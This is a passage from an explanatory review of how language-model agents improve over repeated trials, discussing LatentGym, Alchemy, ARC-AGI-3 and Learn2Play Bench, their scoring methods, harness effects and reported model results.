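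An agent may also never use the record it has kept. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues repeatedly revised an agent's memory for a benchmark of customer-service tasks such as returns and exchanges, then tested the revisions on 86 held-out tasks. One revision scored 57.8%, against 54.1% for the starting memory, but the logs showed that the agent had not consulted the new memory on any of the 86 tasks, so the revision could not explain the higher score. The difference was also well within the noise, since two runs with the same memory could plausibly differ by about 7 points. Counting how often an agent retrieves a record is an easy way to check whether the record went unused.

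Retrieval alone doesn't show that a record helps. Yu and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the same library of written skills on the full set of 114 tasks. With the harness but no skills, the agent succeeded 82.0% of the time. Success was 83.6% when the harness supplied the matching skill just before the agent changed an order, but 65.6% when the whole library was in the context on every turn and the model chose what to use. The skills therefore made at most a small difference when supplied at the right moment, and did harm when the model had to choose among them.

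### LatentGym's handover test

A flat learning curve is as ambiguous as a rising one. There may have been nothing to learn, the agent may have missed what there was to learn, or it may have noticed but failed to act on it. Mittal and colleagues built LatentGym to separate these explanations. It has seven text games: number guessing, Hangman, Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, word ladders, a choice among five buttons that pay out with different probabilities, and a game in which the player sees 20 values one at a time and must stop at the largest. For each sequence of games, the experimenter chooses a hidden structure, such as "every word ends in -able" or "the best button alternates between red and purple", and so knows what there was to learn.

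The experimenter can also control how much learning that structure helps. Learning two recurring numbers between 1 and 1,000 saves about 7.5 guesses per game. Learning ten recurring numbers between 1 and 100 saves only about three, so even a good learner would improve little. As a further check, the experimenter can compare a prompt that doesn't mention a shared pattern with one that hints there may be a pattern and one that describes it. If the hint helps, the agent probably wasn't looking for a pattern without it. The experimenter also chooses whether to tell the agent the right answer after a failed game or only that it failed.

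The handover test separates gathering useful experience, which Mittal and colleagues call exploration, from putting it to use, which they call exploitation. Agent A plays the first K games of a sequence. Agent B then receives the full record and plays the rest. The score is the reward after the handover:

R_tail(A → B) = r_{K+1} + r_{K+2} + … + r_N

To compare A and B as explorers, the experimenter lets each of them gather a record and has the same agent C use both. To compare them as exploiters, C gathers the record and each of them uses it:

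exploration gain of B over A = R_tail(B → C) − R_tail(A → C)

exploitation gain of B over A = R_tail(C → B) − R_tail(C → A)

C is either A or B, and Mittal and colleagues report the results for both choices.

Suppose the two agents are on the support desk, with a handover after four of ten tickets and one point for each later ticket fixed at the first attempt (the numbers are invented). A changes several settings at once, so its record rarely shows which change helped, while B changes one at a time. The last six tickets score 2 points when A does all the work, 3.5 when B gathers the record and A uses it, 3 when A gathers it and B uses it, and 5 when B does everything. With A as the fixed partner, B's exploration gain is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 and its exploitation gain is 3 − 2 = 1. With B as the partner, the gains are 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. B is better at both jobs, but its record adds more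 points when the agent using it can use it well. An agent that ignored its records would show an exploration gain of zero, however informative they were.

The exploitation gain can also include ordinary skill. If B fixes 80% of tickets and A fixes 60%, and neither ever looks at the record, B still earns 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 more points over the last six tickets, which the formula counts as better use of experience. Running both agents on the same tickets with an empty record and subtracting the difference in their scores would remove this effect. Mittal and colleagues partly control for skill by comparing a model trained on sequences with a copy trained on single games, which had also become better at the games. Most of the sequence-trained model's advantage in number guessing came from exploitation, while exploration mattered more in Hangman.

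### How three models failed

Mittal and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through LatentGym and describe three kinds of failure.

Mittal and colleagues call the simplest failure adaptation neglect, in which the model starts every game from scratch. In the Claude run with three recurring numbers, 592 was the answer in games 2, 4, 6 and 9, and Claude needed 9, 10, 10 and 10 guesses. The prompt had not mentioned a pattern, and Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reasonably avoid assuming one. But trying an old answer wastes only about one guess if it's wrong and saves about eight if it's right, so it lowers the expected number of guesses whenever the chance of a repeat is above one in nine. If the targets were random, a repeat within the first four games would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so Claude had good reason to try the old answers first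 from game 5 onwards.

In adaptation breakdown, a model identifies some of the structure but fails to act on it. A clear example comes from a series of games in which Gemini had to find numbers between 365 and 10,365, with a prompt that hinted at a pattern. Before the tenth game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the nine earlier answers ran from 1,461 to 2,278, far below the upper limit. It then opened with 5,365, the midpoint of the full range, and took 13 guesses. Searching only the part of the range where the earlier answers had fallen would have saved about three guesses, which would have raised its reward only slightly.

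Adaptation miscalibration means a model relies too heavily on what it has been told. GPT-4o played a version of a number-guessing game in which the targets came from two separate ranges, and the prompt explained this. By game 8, it had placed the ranges at 2,501–3,000 and 5,900–6,399. It guessed 2,750 and was told that the target was higher. The target was 2,805, but GPT-4o jumped to the upper range, worked down from there, and ran out of its 30 guesses. Binary search would have found the number in at most 14 guesses.

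The evidence for miscalibration is weaker than the evidence for neglect. Mittal and colleagues ran only five sequences for each combination of model, hidden structure, prompt and feedback, and they picked the published examples to illustrate the failures. In one example, Claude chose among five buttons and earned 6.65 with a vague hint but only 4.31 with the supposedly full description. But Claude earned 4.76 in another sequence with the vague hint, so much of the drop could be ordinary variation. Claude also learned from the full description only that the best colour changed predictably, and still had to discover that it alternated between red and purple. Claude may have been misled by a partial clue, which is different from misusing a rule it had been given.

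None of the three is among the newest models, and there seem to be no published LatentGym results for their successors. The closest later evidence comes from other games. *S3Gym*, a 2026 benchmark of seven text games, tested agents that kept their full history, agents that kept summaries and agents that learned through training. Improvement depended heavily on the game and often failed to transfer, and *S3Gym* concludes that recognizing success is not the same as learning a reusable way to achieve it. Newer models can improve in some settings, such as the games of Li and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had learning gains of 23.8 and 23.0 points. But a player who ignores the hidden rules of those games will usually do badly, whereas halving the range wins every ordinary number game, so a model that learns a rule when it needs one can still overlook a shortcut when its usual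 method works.

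## Alchemy: a test with a known best possible score

A learning curve is easier to interpret when the experimenter can calculate what a perfect learner would score on the same trials. Alchemy, a game which a DeepMind team published in 2021, comes close to allowing this because one short procedure generates all its hidden rules. The agents the team trained on it did little better than random play. Language models have since done better, but their scores don't show how much they learned from one trial to the next.

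### Stones, potions and the hidden chemistry

In *Alchemy*, each trial begins with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each one shows whether it is worth −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron before the trial ends. In the 3D version, the player sees the table in first person and has 60 seconds. In the symbolic version, the player gets a list of the stones and potions and has 20 moves.

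The hidden structure is the "chemistry", the rules that link potions, appearances and values. It stays the same for a sequence of ten trials, although each trial has new stones and potions. The next sequence has a new chemistry.

Sawyer and colleagues published a log of Gemini 2.5 playing a text version, which shows what a player has to find out. In the logged sequence, a large, blue, pointy stone was worth 15 points and a small, blue, pointy one was worth 1. Turquoise potions made stones larger but, as far as Gemini could tell, worked only on purple ones. To improve the small blue stone, a player therefore had to turn it purple with a red potion, which lowered its value to −1, then enlarge it with a turquoise potion, which raised its value to 1, and then turn it blue again with a green potion, which raised its value to 15. A player who made only moves that raised a stone's value would have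 left this stone at 1.

Every chemistry is a variation on a cube. Each corner is one possible appearance and has three hidden coordinates, each either −1 or +1. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that the corner where all three are +1 is worth 15 instead of 3. Potions move stones along the edges. There are 109 possible arrangements of usable edges, 4 × 8 ways to match the corners to visible features, and 8 × 6 ways to match potion colours to directions, so the number of chemistries is

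109 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 6 = 167,424

Five principles hold in all of them:

- Within a sequence, stones that look the same behave the same, and so do potions of the same colour.
- Only eight appearances occur, and potions move stones only along the edges of the cube.
- Each potion colour moves stones in a single direction.
- Potions come in three fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise.
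- Some edges may be missing, as in the log, but the gaps follow regular patterns.

These principles save a lot of experimenting. A player who knows about the pairs and sees a red potion turn a blue stone purple can infer what a green potion does without using one up.

### Calculating what a good learner would score

Since the team knows how the game draws its chemistries, it could program an "ideal observer", a player that makes the best use of every result. The ideal observer starts with all the possible chemistries, each weighted by its probability. The game is deterministic, so each result eliminates every chemistry that predicted something else. After any series of results,

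P(chemistry | results) = P(chemistry) ÷ (total P of all chemistries that fit the results)

for each chemistry that fits, and zero for the others. Before every move, the ideal observer works through all the available actions and their possible outcomes to the end of the trial, then picks the action with the highest expected score. It tries an unfamiliar potion when the expected benefit of doing so outweighs the cost.

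The team compared the ideal observer with two other programmed players. The "oracle" is given the chemistry from the start. The "random heuristic" dips random stones in random potions, puts a stone in the cauldron once it reaches 15 points, and keeps no record of the results. Over 1,000 sequences, the oracle averaged 288.5 points, the ideal observer 284.4 and the random heuristic 145.7. Thirty stones at 15 points each would total 450, but the potions a stone needs are often unavailable.

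The ideal observer's score is not quite the best possible. Planning across all ten trials would take too much computation, so the observer plans only to the end of the current trial. In principle, a player could beat it by giving up points in the first trial to learn more. But no player can beat the oracle on average, so the best possible score is at most about 4 points higher than the ideal observer's.

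### The agents of 2021

The team trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one using the V-MPO algorithm with a transformer and the other using the IMPALA algorithm with a recurrent network. Both kept their memory between the trials of a sequence. To get above zero in the 3D game, they first had to practise on a single chemistry with extra rewards for using potions. In the final test, V-MPO averaged 156.2 points, closing about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. IMPALA averaged 140.2 points, which was below the heuristic's score.

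The team concluded that the agents had failed at meta-learning, and investigated V-MPO to find out why. A copy trained on a billion sequences of the symbolic game, which requires no vision or movement, averaged 155.4, so difficulty with seeing or moving could not explain the low score. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, but V-MPO did not. V-MPO's choices also resembled those of a simulated player that didn't know about the opposite pairs. Yet V-MPO's apparently aimless dipping produced enough evidence for the ideal observer to work out most of the chemistry. In the terms of LatentGym's handover test, V-MPO explored well enough but did not exploit what it found.

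When the team added the current chemistry to V-MPO's input, its score on the symbolic game rose almost to the ideal observer's. A list of the chemistries that were still possible also helped a great deal, and with it V-MPO began to use fewer potions in later trials. V-MPO could evidently use knowledge that it had not worked out for itself. When the team also trained V-MPO to predict simple facts, such as how many stones of each kind were on the table, it came close to the ideal observer on the symbolic game with no special information at test time. The original failure therefore owed a lot to how the team had trained the network and wasn't a fixed limit of the network.

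Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, took another route on the symbolic version. They had a transformer learn to predict the next observation and reward from a million sequences of random play, a thousandth of the number that V-MPO had used. Before each move, a search program used these predictions to simulate possible futures. The average score depended heavily on the number of steps in the search:

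| Search steps per move | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The best of these results is 88% of the ideal observer's score. Pinon and colleagues tuned the search for 1,250 steps, which may have lowered the scores at other settings. Still, the same network, with the same knowledge of how chemistries work, scored anywhere from well below random play to well above V-MPO depending on the search. An Alchemy score therefore depends on planning as well as learning, so a low score does not prove that an agent has failed to learn the rules.

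### Language models and the effect of summaries

Sawyer and colleagues turned the symbolic game into text and tested four language models that had not been trained on it: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o. The first three reason at length before answering. Each score was a fraction of what the oracle would have earned with the same stones and potions, so 1 is perfect. Going by the 2021 averages, the random heuristic gets about 0.5. The researchers measured improvement as the mean score on the last five trials minus the score on the first trial.

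The experiment combined two kinds of help. One was a statement of principles in the prompt: the highest and lowest stone values, the opposite pairs, and the fact that the game is deterministic. It didn't mention the cube or the missing edges. The other was a running summary. After each trial, the model wrote a new summary based on that trial and its previous summary. In the next trial, it saw the summary in place of the full record. Each model played ten sequences in each of the four conditions:

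| Help given | Average score | Significant improvement over the trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini and o4-mini beat the random heuristic | No model |
| Principles | Much higher for all but Gemini, which rose slightly | Gemini, Claude |
| Summaries | Higher for all, but by less than with principles | Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT-4o |
| Both | About the same as with principles alone | Similar to either kind of help alone |

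Sawyer and colleagues take this as evidence that writing summaries led the models to extract much the same information as was in the stated principles. The similar scores in the second and fourth conditions fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the models were already playing about as well as they could once they had the principles.

It is also unclear why the summaries helped. Writing them made the model draw conclusions after each trial, but they also gave it much less text to work from than the full record of up to nine trials. If drawing conclusions made the difference, the benefit came from a step that any harness can require. If the shorter text did, a newer model that handles long records better might not need summaries. Testing a model with both the summary and the full record would help separate the two explanations.

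When Sawyer and colleagues removed any one of the three stated principles, Claude did just as well, but ChatGPT-4o fell back to the level of the random heuristic. Claude did much worse when they removed all three.

### An unannounced change of chemistry

In another experiment, Sawyer and colleagues let each model play twenty trials in a row and replaced the chemistry after the tenth without telling the model. The models wrote summaries, and the prompt included information about the stone values and the opposite pairs. It omitted that the game was deterministic, since that would have been false across the change.

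After the change, Gemini 2.5's and Claude 3.7's scores dropped at first and then returned to their earlier level. ChatGPT-4o had been playing well and improving, but its scores became indistinguishable from the random heuristic's, as were o4-mini's. Apparently, a model that can learn one set of rules can't always replace it with another. Of three older models without extended reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recovered, so recovery doesn't require extended reasoning. The other two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, played at the random level throughout.

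Without summaries or stated principles, the performance of both Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 collapsed after the chemistry changed. Gemini's result is more informative, because Claude had not clearly beaten the random heuristic without this help even when the chemistry stayed the same. One plausible reason for the collapse is that a full record keeps ten trials of outdated results in the model's context, while a summary can drop them. But Sawyer and colleagues removed the summaries and stated principles together, so the experiment does not show which one the models had relied on.

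### Two meanings of meta-learning

The two papers use "meta-learning" differently, even though three people worked on both. In *Alchemy*, it means learning the principles that hold across chemistries through experience with a great many of them. Those principles then allow a fast inner loop, in which the agent works out the current chemistry. Sawyer and colleagues define meta-learning as getting better at new tasks through experience of related ones, and measure it by improvement over the ten trials with one chemistry. They wiped the context before each new sequence, so nothing a model discovered about one chemistry could help it with the next. Their main experiments therefore measure cross-trial learning, and a model could do well on them without discovering any general principle.

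Gemini's log contains a small example. After the fifth trial, its summary correctly gave the most valuable appearance and described turquoise potions as enlarging purple stones. It also recorded that pink potions have no effect. But pink is the opposite of turquoise in every chemistry, so it must shrink large purple stones. Gemini had learned enough about this chemistry to score well and had still missed one consequence of a principle that holds in all of them. (This is a single log, from a run without stated principles.)

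A side experiment came closer to the 2021 meaning. Sawyer and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, records of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first trial with each of one, two or four other chemistries. A model could not work out the current chemistry from these records, but it could learn how chemistries work in general. The effects were small and inconsistent, and a model with these examples clearly beat the random heuristic in only one case. Four trials are very little experience compared with the billion sequences used to train V-MPO, so the result is weak evidence about what a longer record might do.

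### Why a very good learner can show little improvement

The first trial of a sequence rules out most of the possible chemistries, which leaves the ideal observer little to gain afterwards. In the 2021 averages, it scores 4.1 points less than the oracle over the whole sequence. Even if it lost all of those points in the first trial, it would score about 24.8 in that trial and 28.9 in each later one, an improvement of roughly 0.14 on Sawyer and colleagues' scale. A model that also has to discover the principles has more room to improve.

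Sawyer and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5, which had a strong first trial. Without help, the other models' scores started low and stayed low. Gemini's potion use supports the idea that improvement can be hard to see in the score. With summaries, it cut its potion use over the sequence significantly more than the other models did, but its already high average score rose only a little.

Mistakes unrelated to learning also lower the score. When the prompt stated the principles, Claude put at least one stone with a negative value into the cauldron in 20–25% of trials, which loses points. Even the random heuristic never does this. The marker shows each stone's value, so avoiding the mistake requires no knowledge of the chemistry.

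Ten sequences per condition are also too few to detect modest learning. With ten results, the average improvement has to be more than about 0.7 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. If improvement varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.2, an ideal observer with a true improvement of 0.14 would miss that threshold about half the time. A non-significant improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model learned nothing. Similarly, a significant result with summaries and a non-significant one without them don't establish that the two conditions differ. Average scores rose with summaries for all four models, which is more convincing evidence that summaries help.

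### From "summaries help" to "no intrinsic barrier"

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that there is probably no intrinsic barrier to future foundation agents mastering these abilities more fully. Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment, since three of the models improved across trials when the harness supplied summaries, with no change to their weights. That is enough to refute the claim that a language model with fixed weights can never improve this way.

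The prediction about future agents needs more support, because it assumes that what models lack in harder tasks is also something like a summary. Alchemy is a favourable case: its rules are deterministic, each potion gives immediate feedback, and a page of notes can describe a whole chemistry. In longer or noisier tasks, a model may not be able to tell which of its many decisions led to a poor result, leaving it with nothing reliable to write down.

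A test by Epoch AI on a more complicated game shows that encouraging a model to take notes is not always enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and Epoch AI told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their attempts. They showed very little sign of learning, and all three stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21, even though they are newer than any model that Sawyer and colleagues tested. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours and mastery can take dozens, so the result doesn't contradict the Alchemy findings, but it gives reason to doubt that a method that works on short, tidy trials will work equally well on long ones.

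There seem to be no published Alchemy results for language models released in 2026. Researchers still use the game for other purposes. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) gives transformers example transformations from one chemistry and trains them to predict others, while *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses a simplified version to study how a purpose-trained transformer can guide the choice of experiments. Neither shows how a current language model would do over ten trials. Anyone who runs that test will also have to check whether the model already knows the rules. The models Sawyer and colleagues questioned knew nothing about the potion pairs, but the rules have been public since 2021, and a newer model might recognize the game and start with principles it was supposed to discover.

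## Games whose rules no agent has seen: ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench

As with Alchemy, improvement on any familiar task may come partly from recall. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to prevent this by using games with invented rules. ARC-AGI-3 uses wordless puzzle games, and Learn2Play Bench uses text games in which common sense is often misleading.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, describes it in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The earlier puzzles came with worked examples. In the new games, the player has to discover the controls and the goal by acting.

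Each game shows a 64×64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is deliberately easy and introduces the basic interaction. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Each game is thus a sequence of trials, one per level, except that the trials get harder.

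The designers allowed only knowledge that people bring to any game: objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They used no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that luck would not get anyone past the later levels.

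ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of the withheld games, called the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

These precautions rule out a memorized solution, but a developer could still generate many similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model can therefore have had plenty of practice at similar games even if it has never seen the one it is tested on.

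### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize counts every action a player takes on a level, whether to explore or to carry out a plan. Thinking is free. The score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. Because of the square, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 earns 1%.

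Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels,

game score = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) ÷ 15

where S₁ to S₅ are the level scores. The game score also cannot exceed the weight of the completed levels, so an agent that stops after level 4 earns at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented run:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
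|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 4.42, so the game score is 4.42 ÷ 15 = 29.5%. Completing the last level at the human pace would raise it to 62.8%. (ARC Prize states a maximum level score of 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%. The difference matters only when a fast level makes up for a slow one.) In official tests, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the agent that took 100 actions against the human 10 would get nothing for that level.

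ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed it, so 100% is not the typical tester's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it describes a fairly successful player.

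A high score requires quick learning, but not necessarily learning across levels. An agent that remembered nothing from earlier levels but understood each new one at once would do very well. To isolate cross-trial learning, an experimenter could compare the agent's performance on level 5 with and without its record of levels 1 to 4. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes the related objection that action efficiency describes behaviour without identifying the ability that produced it. A person and a model may finish in the same number of moves but understand the game quite differently.

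### From 0.50% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games, after rescoring, was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* reports that an earlier formula had put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. An agent would score 0.50% over 55 five-level games if it completed the first level of about four games at the human pace and no other levels.

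GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning and noticed that the model had translated puzzles into algebra. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting and in the more favourable harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they solved. Low scores therefore come mostly from levels that a model never works out.

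By late November, several models scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, in line with Astra's better result, so the other high scores may come from similar set-ups.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank these leaders, but it still separates other models sharply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, which used static puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%), but they score 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Unless a difference in harness explains most of that gap, solving puzzles from examples and discovering rules by acting are quite different abilities.

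ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize also says it is still working out how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

### What the second harness adds

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same hidden games under different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

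OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI made both changes at once in this comparison, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

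ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results both with and without those settings.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings. In the Provider Adapter harness, the lowest score was 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best Standard result. The 99.9% Provider Adapter run also cost less than the 62.7% Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

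So the 99.9% measures the model and harness together, as does the 62.7%, since no agent can play without a harness. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what will matter later and write it down, because everything else disappears. That is part of learning from experience, and a support agent that takes poor notes will struggle for the same reason. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in a situation it was not trained for. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models under the same conditions, and the 99.9% is better for predicting what a customer's agent can do. The jump from Sol's 7.78% to Astra's 99.9%, which TNW admits it published without the caveat, compares scores from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the improvement is from 7.78% to 62.7%, still a factor of eight.

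The Provider Adapter was not written for these games, unlike the harnesses ARC Prize had warned about. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness around three public games, and it let a model run code to search its own history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A harness like that can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, while retained reasoning contains only the model's own. However, outsiders can't read Astra's preserved reasoning, so they can't check which lessons it carried from one level to the next.

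### Learn2Play Bench

Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some deliberately counterintuitive. In one, working hard doesn't advance the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and must infer his tastes from what he refuses. The agent sees a goal, a list of possible actions and, after each action, a description of the result. It receives a score at the end.

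Ten games are fixed, so every attempt starts from the same situation. The other ten are re-shuffled, with the characters, objects or layout changing between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Agents get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five attempts at each of the other fifteen. The five hardest games together count for half the total. The protocol calls for three separate sequences per game.

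Li and colleagues chose text partly because they think ARC-AGI-3 results also depend on vision. Vision may matter less than this suggests, since the models receive the grid as text and Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game once it had a suitable harness.

All eleven backbones ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness with file and command-line tools. "Peak" is the average of the best score in each sequence, and gain and slope are the measures of improvement defined earlier:

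| Backbone | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
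| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest scores. Qwen 3.8 Max improves the most, but its lead is doubtful because the four largest gains are within 4 points of each other, which is less than the noise in Claude Opus 5's runs without memory.

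Some of the differences between the models are visible in the logs. Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to choose which property of the food to test next, while GPT-5 Mini, in one run, kept picking dishes by their position on the menu. A model could also fail after working out the rules. In Haunted Inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but then assigned rooms in order of arrival, which left no safe room for a later guest. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with fewer options.

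The harness has a large effect here too. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and its learning gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Claude Opus 5's peak rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, higher than the newer Opus 5.5's peak in OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training models with these harnesses and adapting the harnesses to the models. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the harnesses as the cause.

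### Raw records against written lessons

Li and colleagues also conclude that keeping the full record of earlier attempts can work better than summarizing it. Outside OpenCode, they compared using no memory, keeping the raw record, and applying one of four methods that process the record: Reflexion, EvoTest, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which writes lessons much as Reflexion does.

| Method | Kimi K3: peak | Kimi K3: mean | Kimi K3: gain | Opus 5: peak | Opus 5: mean | Opus 5: gain |
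|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | 4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 0.7 |
| No memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The claim holds with Kimi K3 as the backbone but not with Claude Opus 5. With Kimi K3, the raw record has the best peak and the largest gain, and it ties for the best mean. With Claude Opus 5, it ranks third on all three measures, while EvoTest has the best peak and mean and ReasoningBank has the largest gain.

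Li and colleagues think that written lessons can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule, and they give a good example from Gemforge, a game about combining ingredients. After one combination failed, EvoTest with Claude Opus 5 wrote an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. But EvoTest also had the highest average scores of any method with Opus 5, so the example shows a danger of written lessons without showing that raw records are better overall.

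The runs without memory allow a fairer estimate of what the raw record contributed. Subtracting the no-memory gain from the raw-record gain leaves 16.6 points for Kimi K3 and 16.5 for Claude Opus 5. On this measure the two models learned equally well from raw records, and the difference in their reported gains comes from the scores they would have had anyway. (The subtraction also adds the noise of both runs, so the near-perfect match is partly luck.)

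### The best people and the average agent

Li and colleagues also report that top human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers picked out the best one, three and five by peak score. The best player's peak averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

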